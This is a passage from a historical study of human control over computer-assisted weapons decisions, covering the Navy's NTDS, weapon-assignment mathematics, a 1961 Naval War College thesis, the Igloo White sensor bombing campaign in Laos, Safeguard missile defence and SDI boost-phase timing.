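On the first ships to carry it, NTDS could not fire weapons. It passed targets to a separate weapons direction system, which another crew member used to load and launch the missiles. The Navy kept the two systems apart because NTDS was unproven. As confidence grew, the project officers proposed merging them, which would remove 7,000 pounds of equipment, free two people and save seconds in an attack. Engineers in the weapons bureau resented losing territory, and one supposedly put in for retirement when he heard that the missile firing key would move to an NTDS panel. The first ship with the merged system, USS *Wainwright*, entered service in January 1966. Boslaugh's *Moving the Firing Key to NTDS* makes clear that a person still worked the key. The recommendation and the launch now passed through the same equipment, but the Navy left automatic missile firing to later systems such as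 Aegis.

### The mathematics of assigning weapons

The NTDS program chose weapons by rules. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to military and business decisions, usually state the problem as a quantity to make as small as possible:

minimise Σᵢ *V*ᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ)

*V*ᵢ is the value of threat *i*, meaning the harm it will do if it gets through, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon *j* destroys it. *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon *j* goes to threat *i* and 0 otherwise, and each weapon can go to only one threat. Π multiplies the threat's chances of surviving each weapon assigned to it, and Σ adds up the expected harm from all the threats. The formula assumes that one weapon's success or failure does not affect another's.

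This example has three threats and two weapons. Bomber A, heading for a carrier, has a value of 10, and Bomber B, heading for a cruiser, has a value of 6. Aircraft C is unidentified, and someone has given it a value of 3 because it may be hostile. A missile battery has a 0.6 chance of destroying A, 0.7 for B and 0.8 for C. For a fighter, the chances are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The two weapons can be assigned in nine ways, and the five best leave the following expected harm.

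| Missile battery | Fighter | Harm left if A is worth 10 | Harm left if A is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 9.8 | 14.8 |
| A | A | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| C | A | 11.6 | 16.6 |
| A | B | 11.8 | 15.8 |
| A | C | 11.8 | 15.8 |

With A worth 10, the best plan sends the missiles at B and the fighter at A. It leaves 10 × 0.5 from A, 6 × 0.3 from B and 3 from C, or 9.8 in all. The missiles are only slightly better than the fighter against A, the most dangerous bomber, but the fighter is almost useless against B.

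Human judgement enters through the values. Engineers can estimate the chances of a hit from test firings, but no test shows how many cruisers a carrier is worth. If an officer doubles the value of A to 20, the best plan sends both weapons at A and leaves the cruiser undefended, even though the aircraft and weapons have not changed. The best plan switches at a value of 14. The treatment of C also rests on a hidden judgement. Given enough weapons, the formula would always send one at C, because it leaves out the harm of shooting down an airliner unless somebody adds it.

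### A student's case for automatic decisions

In March 1961, seven months before the sea trials, a student at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, argued that computers should go further than NTDS and make some decisions themselves. The thesis, *The Role of Computers in Operations at Sea*, did not state Navy policy. The student admitted to having no technical qualifications and wrote for officers who also had none.

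The author wrote that NTDS itself was "not designed to replace humans". People monitored it at every critical point and could override it, and its weapon assignments "require human approval and action before being transmitted as orders". The officer approved an order assigning a weapon, and someone else still had to fire it. But a ship with NTDS would already have nearly all the equipment it needed for automatic decisions. The Navy would mainly have to write different programs.

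To find out which decisions suited a computer, the author borrowed two distinctions from lecturers at the college. In a 1957 lecture there, Herbert Simon, a leading scholar of how organisations make decisions, distinguished encounter decisions from set-piece ones. An encounter decision responds to an event that requires immediate action, such as an air attack, while a set-piece decision allows plenty of time to plan. W. A. Reitzel distinguished puzzles from difficulties. A puzzle has one correct answer that can be calculated or measured, while a difficulty has no final solution and calls for a choice. In the author's example, the effect of a nuclear weapon on a given target is a puzzle, and the general use of such weapons in war is a difficulty. Many real decisions contain elements of both.

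The best candidates for automatic decisions were problems that recurred in the same form during encounters. A programmer had to anticipate the problem months ahead, list the possible actions and decide how to value the results, which ruled out most problems. The gain was greatest in encounters because people decide worst there. An officer with only seconds to decide falls back on trained habit, and a program written calmly by capable people might do better. The author did not expect a computer to decide better than a good officer who had time to think.

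The author also thought that automation could give a commander more control. In a fast air battle, a commander had to accept most of his staff's work without question. If a computer handled the routine choices by criteria he had approved, he could attend to the larger ones. The argument is clever, but the commander would then depend on programmers ashore instead of a staff in the same room. The author saw part of this problem, and held that a commander must understand and approve the program's criteria and take responsibility for the programmer's work as he would for a subordinate's. The fault in *Oriskany*'s clock, found in the trials that followed, shows a limit to this, because a commander could have understood and approved every criterion in that program and still had no chance of finding the wrong instruction.

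The thesis lists these examples of decisions that might be both possible and worthwhile to automate:

- assigning weapons to targets
- the disposition of forces
- the choice of methods, units and techniques for an attack
- measures to protect friendly forces when using atomic weapons
- evaluation, assignment and the decision to fire in ballistic missile defence
- manoeuvring and navigation
- air and antisubmarine searches
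- classifying and identifying aircraft, submarines and electronic signals

Missile defence is the only entry that explicitly includes the decision to fire. The time pressure makes it an encounter decision, but it is less obviously a puzzle. Whether an interceptor can reach a warhead can be calculated, but the decision to fire when the radar may be wrong depends partly on how much worse it would be to miss a real attack than to fire at nothing, which makes it a difficulty by the author's own definition. Identification is also a problem because, although an aircraft has only one true identity, the computer may not have enough data to establish it.

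The author considered human override "both feasible and desirable", but thought it could waste the time that automation had saved. The thesis therefore suggests a time limit on human intervention, so that "human indecision" would not cancel the advantage of speed. Instead of waiting for approval, the system would then have acted unless someone vetoed its decision in time. The author proposed no particular limit, though the value of the veto would have depended on how long people had to use it.

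The author described a method for assigning weapons similar to the one planned for NTDS. When a weapon became free, the computer would list the targets that weapon could reach and give each a threat index, which took into account the damage the target might do and its chance of surviving the weapons already assigned to it. From the most dangerous group, the computer would pick the target that would release its bombs or missiles soonest. The author summarized this as choosing the target "nearest in time and least engaged".

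This is quick, but it deals with one weapon at a time. In the example of the three aircraft, suppose the index is value times chance of survival and the missile battery becomes free first. The battery goes to A, which has the highest index at 10. That cuts A's index to 4, so when the fighter becomes free it goes to B, at 6. The expected harm is 11.8, compared with 9.8 for the best plan. A small force could check every combination, but ten threats and eight weapons have 100 million. In that case, a simple rule that gives a fair answer in time may be the better choice.

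### The carrier and the cruiser

The author also wanted to use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on an opponent's choices. In the example, a version of a standard textbook game, a carrier and a missile cruiser sail one behind the other. An enemy pilot sees two large ships on radar but cannot tell which is which. The fleet chooses whether the carrier sails in front or behind, and the pilot chooses which ship to attack. The numbers are the carrier's percentage chance of survival.

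| Carrier's position | Enemy attacks first ship | Enemy attacks second ship |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 60 | 100 |
| Behind | 100 | 80 |

If the fleet must always use the same formation, it should keep the carrier behind, where the cruiser protects it better and its chance of survival is never below 80 per cent. But an enemy who learns this will always attack the second ship. The fleet does better by choosing at random, putting the carrier ahead with probability *q*. If the pilot attacks the first ship, the carrier's chance of survival is 60*q* + 100(1 − *q*), or 100 − 40*q*. If he attacks the second, it is 100*q* + 80(1 − *q*), or 80 + 20*q*. The lower of these two figures is highest when they are equal, which happens when *q* is one third. The carrier should therefore be ahead one time in three, which gives it an 86 2/3 per cent chance of survival. By the same calculation, the pilot should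 attack the second ship two times in three.

When the carrier is ahead one time in three, its chance of survival is 86 2/3 per cent whichever ship the pilot attacks. The author was therefore wrong to claim that the fleet would gain even more if the enemy used any other strategy. The fleet could gain from an enemy's poor strategy only by changing how often the carrier went ahead, which the enemy could then exploit.

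The game also raises a problem for human override that the author did not discuss. Suppose a computer makes the random choice and an officer may veto it. When the computer puts the carrier ahead, where an attack on it is twice as likely to destroy it, the officer has a defensible reason to move it back. If he does so every time, the carrier is always behind, and an enemy who notices can cut its chance of survival to 80 per cent. His vetoes would then cancel the advantage of choosing at random. To keep that advantage, he would have to accept the method in advance and not veto individual results.

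### Military worth

The author thought the most serious obstacle to automatic decisions was the lack of a good scale of military worth. A program has to compare outcomes, and officers could not say precisely how much one ship or one success was worth in terms of another. Money can serve as the scale for some things. A commander might also decide that losing one carrier equals destroying ten enemy submarines, but this is a personal judgement, and another commander might say five. In the simple form of game theory, one side's loss must also equal the other's gain, so both sides have to value every ship and life alike. The carrier game avoids the problem only by scoring the carrier's survival alone and giving no value to the cruiser or its crew.

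The weapon-assignment rule still depends on a value judgement, even though it bypasses the separate part for values in the paper's diagram of an automatic decision-maker. The threat index includes the damage each target might do, so someone has to decide how to compare damage to a carrier with damage to a cruiser. That judgement is built into the index, which the officer at the console may never question.

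The author thought critics sometimes exaggerated this obstacle, because a rough value is good enough for some decisions, and concluded that the Navy would have to examine each kind of decision separately. The example of the three aircraft supports both points. An officer could give the bomber heading for the carrier any value from 3 to 13 and the computer would recommend the same plan, but at 15 it would recommend taking the missiles away from the cruiser's defence.

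## Sensors and computer-directed bombing in Vietnam

While ships with NTDS tracked aircraft off North Vietnam, the U.S. Air Force was using computers to find trucks in Laos. Under a programme called Igloo White, it dropped sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths through southern Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. The sensors sent signals to a computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where analysts used them to choose places for aircraft to bomb. The system operated from late 1967 until 1972. Unlike SAGE, it directed weapons against a real enemy, and writers have often described it as a war run by computers.

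*The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, traces the programme to Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, who by 1966 doubted that bombing North Vietnam would stop the flow of supplies. That summer a group of university scientists recommended a barrier of sensors and small mines, with aircraft to attack whatever set them off. They warned that the enemy would learn to trick the sensors. Senior commanders in the Pacific disliked the idea, but McNamara went ahead.

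*Igloo White* (Correll, 2004) reports that the network had some 20,000 sensors. Aircraft dropped them in strings of five or six so that at least three in each string would work. Seismic sensors stuck nose-first in the soil and detected vibrations. Acoustic sensors, some of which hung in the trees by their parachutes, picked up the sound of engines and voices. The first models transmitted continuously until their batteries ran down. From October 1968, the staff in Thailand could switch newer models on and off by radio, which saved battery power but required them to guess when trucks would come.

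### One convoy on the trail

Suppose a dozen trucks leave a hidden parking area at dusk and drive past a string of seismic sensors. The sensors' signals are too weak to reach Thailand, so an aircraft circling overhead relays them. The process is automatic until two IBM 360/65 computers at Nakhon Phanom have recorded the activations and matched them with the string's known position.

An analyst then had to judge whether trucks had caused the signals. Wind, thunder, rain and animals, especially frogs, also set off the seismic sensors. An acoustic sensor could pick up sounds from a kilometre away in any direction, so the analyst needed to know the local roads to work out where a noise came from. Colonel Lee Burcham, who ran targeting at the centre in late 1968, remembered recordings of voices that might have been radio interference from an American airfield in Thailand or the Saigon police.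 According to Correll, only the crews of the relay aircraft could listen to the microphones directly, but Nalty describes staff at Nakhon Phanom switching on the newer ones to check for trucks or troops.

The analyst next had to predict where the trucks would be when aircraft arrived. If trucks pass one string of sensors at 21:00 and another, 3 kilometres down the road, at 21:12, they are moving at 15 kilometres an hour. At that speed they will be 5 kilometres beyond the second string at 21:32, which gives the aircraft 20 minutes to get there. But if one truck breaks down and holds up the rest for ten minutes, the bombs will fall 2.5 kilometres ahead of them. In early 1969 the centre laid out special zones with three strings each to measure the size, direction and speed of convoys.

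Official summaries differ on who sent the aircraft. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Construction of the Infiltration Surveillance Center Begins* says the analysts did, while the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* says combat commanders did, after the centre passed them its information. Nalty's history suggests that both arrangements existed. At first the centre could only report a convoy to a flying command post, where a controller had the authority to send aircraft. From November 1968 the centre also controlled some aircraft itself, through controllers who sat near the analysts. If a target could wait, the centre recommended it to Seventh Air Force headquarters, which obtained any clearance it needed from the American embassy in Laos.

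By spring 1969, the flying command post was converting some of the predicted positions into coordinates for loran, a radio navigation system, and radioing them to F-4 Phantom fighter-bombers. Two or more Phantoms flew over the point in single file at the specified time and covered the area with bomblets the size of baseballs. They used area weapons because nobody knew exactly where the trucks were. "We are not bombing a precise point on the ground", Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971.

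| Step | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors and relay aircraft sent the signals, computers recorded them | Aircrews planted the sensors, staff switched on the newer ones |
| Identify | Computers stored and displayed the activations | Analysts judged whether trucks had caused them |
| Predict | Computers supplied sensor positions and traffic data | Analysts chose the point and time |
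| Assign and authorise | Radio carried the orders | Controllers chose aircraft and sent them |
| Fly to the point | Loran gave the aircraft's position | Aircrews flew there |
| Release | On some attacks, a computer fixed the moment | Aircrews released the bombs or consented to the release |

No aircraft went to the convoy unless both the analyst and the controller acted. By the test used for the earlier systems, the centre's computers provided decision support.

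### Who released the bombs

The best-known version of the claim that computers ran these attacks is in *The Closed World* (1996), by the historian Paul Edwards. Edwards writes that computers guided the jets to a square on the map, that the centre's computers could also control the release of the bombs, and that the pilot might have nothing to do but watch. His account does not distinguish between flying the plane, timing the release and choosing the target.

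The Phantoms had human crews, although an autopilot could hold a course. The Air Force tried to fly one aircraft in the programme without a pilot, the small QU-22, but it only relayed signals and carried no bombs. A person on the ground steered it by radio, and on operational flights a pilot sat in the cockpit in case something went wrong. Its engine failed repeatedly, and in 1971 a senior commander authorised the Air Force to give up radio control.

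There were good reasons to let a machine time the release. A bomb keeps most of the aircraft's forward speed as it falls. Without air resistance, a bomb released from an aircraft flying level at 250 metres a second and 5,000 metres up would fall for 32 seconds and travel 8 kilometres forward. Releasing it one second late would move the impact by 250 metres. At night or above cloud, the crew could not see the ground to correct their timing.

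Loran supplied the aircraft's position for this calculation. A receiver in the aircraft compared the arrival times of signals from pairs of ground stations at precisely surveyed locations. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a difference of ten millionths of a second, after correction for any fixed delay between the two stations, means that the aircraft is 3 kilometres closer to one than to the other. That places it on a curve, and a second pair of stations gives another curve that crosses the first at the aircraft's position. By the usual account, a computer in the Phantom compared this position with the target coordinates and could send the release signal itself once the crew had consented.

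In Combat Skyspot, as writers usually describe it, a ground radar tracked the bomber and a computer beside it calculated the release point. A controller radioed headings to the crew and counted down to zero, when a crew member released the bombs. In the loran attack, a computer might have released them. In both cases, a machine determined the moment of release but did not choose the target.

A computer timed the bomb release, much as computers had timed the firing of rockets from 1950s fighters. The fighter pilot could see the bomber on his radar scope, whereas the Phantom crew often had only a set of coordinates and could not tell whether there were any trucks below. The bombs could not fall without the crew's consent, but requiring it did little to catch an analyst's mistake.

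The computers in Thailand probably did not normally control the bomb release either. Under the procedure used in early 1969, people received the predicted position, converted it and passed it on by radio. With a direct electronic link, the computer would have sent the last signal, but an analyst would still have picked the place.

### The work behind the coordinates

In his doctoral thesis on SAGE and the bombing of the Ho Chi Minh Trail, *The Limits of Command and Control*, Young (2021) argues that histories of these systems have paid too much attention to the computer. He points to the photo interpreters and systems analysts who collected and checked the reports of traffic and of "truck kills". In his view, automation created more manual work because these people were needed to put information into a form the computer could use and to vouch for its output.

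Errors in the maps support his view. Photo interpreters found errors of several thousand metres in the standard charts of southern Laos, so a computer could have timed a release perfectly and still put the bombs in the wrong valley. To correct the charts, aircraft with loran photographed the country in blocks ten miles square, and technicians in St. Louis transferred the loran positions of chosen landmarks to existing photographs. Specialists near Saigon had the resulting data in a computer program by mid-1971, but they still needed up to 45 minutes to work out the coordinates of a single point by finding a nearby mountain or river junction and measuring from it. The largest volume of information about the trail came from people looking out of aircraft.

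Edwards and Young are partly answering different questions. A technician who converts map positions may be indispensable without having any say in whether aircraft bomb them. Young's evidence shows that the system could not have run without such people, but not how often they doubted what the computer displayed. Edwards is right that many crews bombed places where they could see no target. Young has the stronger case on who selected those places, since analysts had to interpret the signals and controllers had to send the aircraft.

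### Counting trucks

The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 6,000 trucks on the trail in the dry season of 1968–69, and its claims rose sharply over the next two dry seasons. Few outsiders believed them. Staff of a Senate subcommittee reported in 1971 that most American officials, including Air Force officers, discounted the claims by about 30 per cent. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency devised a formula that cut them by 75 per cent. The two discounts would leave the following totals.

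| Dry season | Air Force claim | Less 30 per cent | Less 75 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

The last claim was larger than the American embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. But the discounts were rough too, and Correll calls the 75 per cent discount arbitrary. He cites the Air Force historian Eduard Mark, who found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported. Mark meant this to show only that the claims were possible. It does not confirm them, because North Vietnam also needed trucks to replace worn-out ones and to enlarge its fleet.

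The Air Force tried to check the claims with photographs. In the dry season of 1969–70, reconnaissance aircraft flew at dawn over stretches of road where crews had reported hits. In the first six weeks, they confirmed 7 of 103 reported hits. Nalty gives several possible explanations. Crews may have reported the wrong coordinates, cloud sometimes delayed the flights by a day, and the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks into the jungle. The photographs therefore did not prove that the other 96 trucks had escaped. Even with so few hits confirmed, the Air Force left its totals unchanged.

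The North Vietnamese also planted false evidence. They built dummy truck parks out of wood and canvas, and put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks so that a second attack would start a convincing fire. They drove animals past the sensors and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool those that detected people by smell. *The Cybernetic Jungle*, an essay on a design school's wiki, quotes a claim that they also played recordings of trucks and drew countless tons of bombs onto empty jungle. Correll's account supports the use of decoys, but the essay is weak evidence for the recordings or the amount of bombing wasted.

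Exaggerated kill claims made the bombing look more effective in the estimates of how much cargo got through, as well as in the count of wrecks. The centre's analysts estimated the number of trucks on the road from sensor activations and sightings, subtracted the reported kills and multiplied the remainder by an average load. If 100 trucks set out and aircrews claimed 40 but destroyed only 10, the analysts would report that 60 loads got through when the real figure was 90.

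The sensors could sometimes show that bombing had failed to close a road. When aircraft had cratered and mined a road but sensors further along still detected trucks, the analysts knew that the enemy had built a bypass. This check worked because the sensor readings did not depend on what the bomber crews believed they had hit. It could not be used on roads without sensors, and the North Vietnamese were building a mile or two of new road a day.

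The CIA wanted to judge the campaign by how much fighting the enemy could sustain in South Vietnam. This avoided counting trucks but left the cause of any change uncertain. Communist forces in the South ran short of food and ammunition in 1969, and a general at the Seventh Air Force credited much of that to the bombing of the trail. Nalty thinks the Communists' heavy losses in the Tet offensive of 1968 also contributed. Sceptics in Washington believed the enemy needed only 10 to 15 truckloads a day, so if 150 set out, aircraft could destroy nine out of ten and still let enough through. Nalty concludes that the campaigns did no more than inconvenience the North Vietnamese.

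### Westmoreland's automated battlefield

In October 1969 General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam until the previous year, forecast that the Army would soon fight in a similar way. "No more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield", he said in *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*. He expected sensors and computers to locate, track and target enemy forces almost instantly, and the first round to be nearly certain to kill. He had been more cautious about McNamara's barrier, which he called a noble idea but highly theoretical.

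Igloo White already had some of the parts he described, including remote sensors, data links and computers that helped to evaluate intelligence. It lacked the precision, because its sensors could only narrow a target's location to a stretch of road, and aircraft needed at least several minutes to get there. It also had not replaced many people with machines. About 400 people worked at the centre alone, in addition to the crews who planted sensors, relayed signals and dropped bombs.

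The forecast also kept a larger role for human commanders than the phrase "automated battlefield" suggests. Westmoreland expected automated fire control, but he described the whole system as one that "materially assists the tactical commander in making sound and timely decisions". He expected soldiers to keep manoeuvring the enemy into positions where firepower could destroy it.

He also imagined battlefields under surveillance 24 hours a day. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks drove the length of the trail into South Vietnam, and the sensors did not detect them.

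## Missile defence from Safeguard to the law requiring a human decision, 1967 to 1988

A controller sending bombers to Laos had several minutes to act, and if he was late he usually missed some trucks. The people in charge of missile defence would have had less time and much more to lose. Ballistic missile defence means destroying an enemy's long-range missiles, or the warheads they release, in flight. According to *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System* (Brown, Fabisch and Rifenberg, 1975), Bell Laboratories began working on it in 1957, and in 1962 an early interceptor successfully met an intercontinental missile fired from California. Missile defence was the one task for which the 1961 Naval War College thesis had suggested automating the decision to fire.

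In September 1967 the United States decided to build a national missile defence system called Sentinel. According to *Chapter 3. SENTINEL SYSTEM*, part of Bell Laboratories' own history of the work, its first purpose was to protect cities from a Chinese attack. It would have had 480 long-range Spartan missiles and 192 short-range Sprints on the mainland. In March 1969 the Nixon administration redirected the project to protect American missile silos from a Soviet attack and renamed it Safeguard. After a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union limited missile defences, the plan for up to twelve sites shrank to one, near Grand Forks in North Dakota. *Missiles*, a page on a website about the Grand Forks site, lists 30 Spartans and 70 Sprints there.

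Bell Laboratories led the development, so its history is the builder's account. It is good evidence of what the designers let the computers do, but much weaker evidence of how officers would have behaved in an attack.

### Seconds from detection to last launch

Both of Safeguard's interceptors carried nuclear warheads. Spartan flew several hundred kilometres and exploded above the atmosphere, where it could destroy an attacking warhead several kilometres away. Sprint had a much smaller warhead and intercepted targets that had already entered the atmosphere. The air slowed decoys and scraps of metal more than real warheads, which made them easier to tell apart, but waiting for this used up most of the remaining time, so Sprint had to be extremely fast. According to Hackaday's *Sprint the Mach 10 Magic Missile That Wasn't Magic Enough* (2024), it reached ten times the speed of sound within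 5 seconds of launch and a height of 30 kilometres after about 15 seconds.

The Army kept the radars' exact ranges secret, but the problem can be illustrated with round numbers. Suppose the long-range radar detects a warhead 2,800 kilometres from its target. The warhead travels at 7 kilometres a second and, near the end of its flight, descends 3 kilometres a second. Suppose also that Spartan averages 2 kilometres a second and must intercept the warhead at least 280 kilometres from the target, and that Sprint intercepts it at a height of 30 kilometres.

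| Seconds after detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Long-range radar detects the warhead |
| 10 | Computer has a trajectory and a predicted point of impact |
| 220 | Last moment to launch a Spartan |
| 360 | Spartan meets the warhead |
| 367 | Warhead falls below 100 kilometres, and the air begins to separate it from decoys |
| 375 | Last moment to launch a Sprint |
| 390 | Sprint meets the warhead |
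| 400 | Impact |

An officer would have three and a half minutes to approve the launch of a Spartan interceptor. For a Sprint, he would have eight seconds from the time the atmosphere began to separate the warhead from the decoys. Intercepting the warhead at 15 kilometres instead of 30 might give him ten more seconds, but the nuclear explosion would be closer to the silos.

The problem was worse for Sprints that had farther to fly. *SPRINT/SPARTAN Performance*, an internet forum thread that quotes an American diplomatic document, gives Sprint's flight time over 50 miles as about 50 seconds. On the timetable above, a Sprint flying that far would have to launch at 340 seconds, while the warhead was still 180 kilometres up and mixed in with its decoys. The designers therefore put most of the Sprints in separate fields near the silos they defended, about 25 miles from the radar that guided them.

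Intercepting a single warhead was easier than stopping a large attack. Johnson, then the Army's technical director for Safeguard, wrote in *Ballistic-Missile Defense Radars* that the real difficulty was making "tens to hundreds of near-simultaneous intercepts" while the radars tracked thousands of objects. If 30 warheads arrived within a minute, an officer who had to approve every interception would have two seconds for each, even if he needed no time to reject decoys.

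An officer could not have judged each shot separately either. The formula given earlier for assigning weapons on ships assumes that one weapon's success does not affect another's. This assumption fails in missile defence because a nuclear explosion can destroy a friendly interceptor nearby (engineers call this fratricide) or leave a patch of sky that radar can't penetrate. The computer therefore had to fit every interception around the others. If an officer had delayed one Sprint by three seconds, it might have flown through the explosion of the next.

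### An engagement run by computer

Safeguard had computers at the long-range radar, at the missile direction center beside the main missile field, and at the Ballistic Missile Defense Center, a command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. An engagement would normally have begun at the long-range radar. Its antenna stayed still while a computer steered the beam electronically, sending new instructions every few milliseconds.

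Most of what this radar detected was harmless. According to *Chapter 5. SAFEGUARD SYSTEM EVALUATION*, the radar's program narrowed down the objects by checking whether each was already known, whether it was a meteor, and whether it would come down in the continental United States. The program then estimated what the enemy was attacking and ranked the objects by the probability that each was a warhead. An officer using NTDS could study a ranking like this before choosing a weapon, but Safeguard's ranking went straight into the program that allocated Spartans.

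People could not have done the tracking, however fast they worked. By Johnson's figures, a processor needed one or two milliseconds to update an object's predicted path, and the radar needed about 100 measurements of each object, spread over several minutes. At 1.5 milliseconds each, 100 updates take 0.15 seconds. Spread over 200 seconds, that is 0.75 milliseconds of work per second for each object, so one processor could track about 1,300 objects. The direction center's computer had ten processors, some of them spares.

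The long-range radar passed its tracks to the direction center, which had a second, more precise radar of its own. There the program chose which missile to use and where and when it should meet the target. For a Sprint, it also chose the launch field. The program kept the explosions clear of one another and of the corridors through which American Minuteman missiles would fly if the President launched them. If the site lost contact with the long-range radar, it could still defend itself because its own radar could search for targets.

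*Chapter 11. DATA PROCESSING SYSTEM* lists launch and guidance orders among the computers' outputs. A launch order left the computer as a 34-bit word, which other equipment converted into voltages that worked relays at the missile field. A mechanism threw the Sprint out of its underground cell, its first stage lit automatically, and it tipped towards its target before the radar had found the missile. The computer continuously modelled the missile's expected path to tell the radar where to look, then lit the second stage and steered the missile by radio until the end of its flight. The computer also directed Spartan's longer, three-stage flight.

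Each step depended on the previous one. In a 1970 test described in the U.S. Army's *SMDC History if at First You Don't Succeed*, a premature signal that the Sprint had launched caused the radar to point its beams in the wrong direction, and the missile was destroyed 0.872 seconds after launch. Nobody at a console could have corrected the error in that time. Engineers later found the fault, and the repeat test in December succeeded.

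### What people controlled

The President had to release the nuclear weapons first. *Chapter 12. BALLISTIC MISSILE DEFENSE CENTER* describes how his permission reached North Dakota. The staff of the Continental Air Defense Command, in an operations centre elsewhere in Cheyenne Mountain, entered it as a coded message called the Nuclear Employment Authority. The message then passed through the missile defence command post. The authority could later be withdrawn through the same equipment.

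A second coded message went from the command post to a switch in every missile cell. While the switch was in its safe position, its contacts interrupted the firing circuits and one of the launch-order signals. BOMARC had a similar break in its wiring, but the officer who closed it still relied on a director to commit each missile. The Army's earlier nuclear weapons had depended on the responsible officers being close by. Safeguard's officers were hundreds of miles away, and they had to be able to release the missiles faster than in any system the government's nuclear safety committee had reviewed.

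Officers at the command post had other controls, some for the whole system and some for single targets.

| Control | Who had it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Employment Authority | Operations centre, after presidential release | Gave or withdrew permission to use the missiles |
| Hostile Identification Enable | Commander | Apparently let the system treat tracks as hostile |
| Nuclear Enable Inhibit | Commander | Apparently blocked the enabling of the missiles |
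| Spartan Hold Fire | Commander | Held back the Spartans |
| Defence mode and missile allocation | Tactical director | Set how the system used its missiles |
| Hold Fire and Cease Engage | Commander and tactical director | Stopped action against a chosen target |
| Force Intercept | Commander | Ordered an interception of a chosen target |

The word "apparently" is necessary because Bell Laboratories named these buttons without fully explaining them. It did explain that Colorado could send two kinds of order. A "directive" appeared on an officer's display in North Dakota and had no effect until he acted on it, while a "control" took effect there automatically. Bell Laboratories didn't say which kind each button sent. If Hold Fire was a directive, a second officer would have had to read it and act before launch to stop a Sprint.

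### Enabling, with a veto

*Chapter 4. SAFEGUARD SYSTEM* most clearly states how the designers saw the crew, describing a person as "a controller rather than an operator". The designers automated the tactical functions wherever this was practical and affordable, and the sequence required no human action except to release the system.

Safeguard would not have fired without a human release. After the release, and with hostile identification also switched on, the computers would have selected targets and launched nuclear missiles at them without further human action until the targets or the missiles ran out. Safeguard was therefore an enabling system in which officers could also veto individual targets. People authorised the battle, and the computers decided, in the sense used here, the individual engagements. This fits Johnson's summary of the human role as to "initiate or veto system response"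 through a chain headed by the President, though he may have meant the response as a whole.

The largest doubt concerns Hostile Identification Enable. If the commander switched it on once for a whole attack, it was part of enabling. But the tactical director also had a control called Hostile Identification. If he had to use it on each track before the system could fire, Safeguard would have been closer to requiring human approval. This is unlikely, because it would have made him a necessary link in every engagement, and the designers said there was no such human link after release. The air defence command's plans and manuals for the system would probably settle the question, and a U.S. Army history names three of them.

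It is also unclear how useful the veto was. An officer who has eight seconds, and needs five to read the display and one to press a button, can perhaps stop one Sprint. Bell Laboratories mentioned a general hold for Spartan but none for Sprint, although its list gave only examples. The command post's computer had a single processor and no spares. The designers thought this acceptable because the computer did not control the radars or the missiles in flight, so its failure would hardly weaken the defence. They seem to have worried less that the same failure could cut off the commander's controls.

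The President was better placed to decide than these officers. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and Safeguard also received warnings from other sensors, so he might have considered a release well before the long-range radar detected anything. (The same warnings would have raised the question of launch on warning, firing American missiles before the Soviet warheads landed.) The system required only one decision from him, covering everything, and he had time to make it.

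### Tests and a short service

Nobody ever tested the whole Safeguard system against a realistic attack. At the Pacific test site on Meck Island, engineers fired Sprint and Spartan interceptors at real missiles, but only at a few targets at a time and without nuclear explosions. The site had no long-range radar, and its software left out battle planning, the part that allocated interceptors among many targets. The tests showed that a computer could guide an interceptor to a warhead once someone had given it a target, but not whether it would choose well among hundreds of targets.

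The engineers relied on simulation for that. They divided the computer at each site in two, and one half generated false radar echoes of an attack while the other half responded as it would in a war. This tested the battle-planning software under heavy load, but only against attacks the engineers had thought of. Bell Laboratories conceded that it was impossible to test every kind of attack exhaustively. The programs that would run during a battle contained 735,000 instructions, and the whole project produced nearly 2.5 million.

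By the usual account, the North Dakota site became fully operational on 1 October 1975, the House of Representatives voted the next day to close it, and the Army shut down the missile radar the following February. On 23 October, three weeks after the vote, General Robert Marshall signed the plan for operating the system. According to CSIS's *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense*, engineers used a Safeguard-era launch control room for interceptor tests in the 1990s. But the system itself ran so briefly that it provides almost no evidence, even from exercises, of how crews would have used their veto.

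The Soviet Union had its own nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow, which the 1972 treaty also permitted, and kept a system there long after Safeguard closed. Its computers had to work under the same shortage of time, so a Soviet officer probably did not approve each short-range launch. Reliable public evidence about the controls and the release of the warheads is too limited to classify the system.

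### The Strategic Defense Initiative and the boost phase

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme on defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023) reprints the speech, in which Reagan offered "a new hope for our children in the 21st century". Supporters hoped for several layers of defence, many of them in space. The first layer would attack missiles during boost, the few minutes when their engines are burning.

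Attacking a missile during boost has advantages because satellites can see its bright flame and it has not yet released its warheads. If it carries ten warheads and fifty decoys, one hit removes sixty objects that the later layers would otherwise have to sort. But the defence has to act within minutes of the first sign of an attack.

Suppose a missile's engines burn for 300 seconds. A satellite detects the flame after 60 seconds, once the missile has climbed above the clouds, and the computers take another 30 to form a track. An interceptor in orbit 600 kilometres away, flying at 6 kilometres a second, needs 100 seconds to arrive. It must leave by the 200th second, so people have 110 seconds to decide. If the enemy builds missiles that burn for only 100 seconds, the interceptor would arrive too late. A laser that had to hold its beam on the missile for 5 seconds could still work, but people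 would have only 5 seconds to decide.

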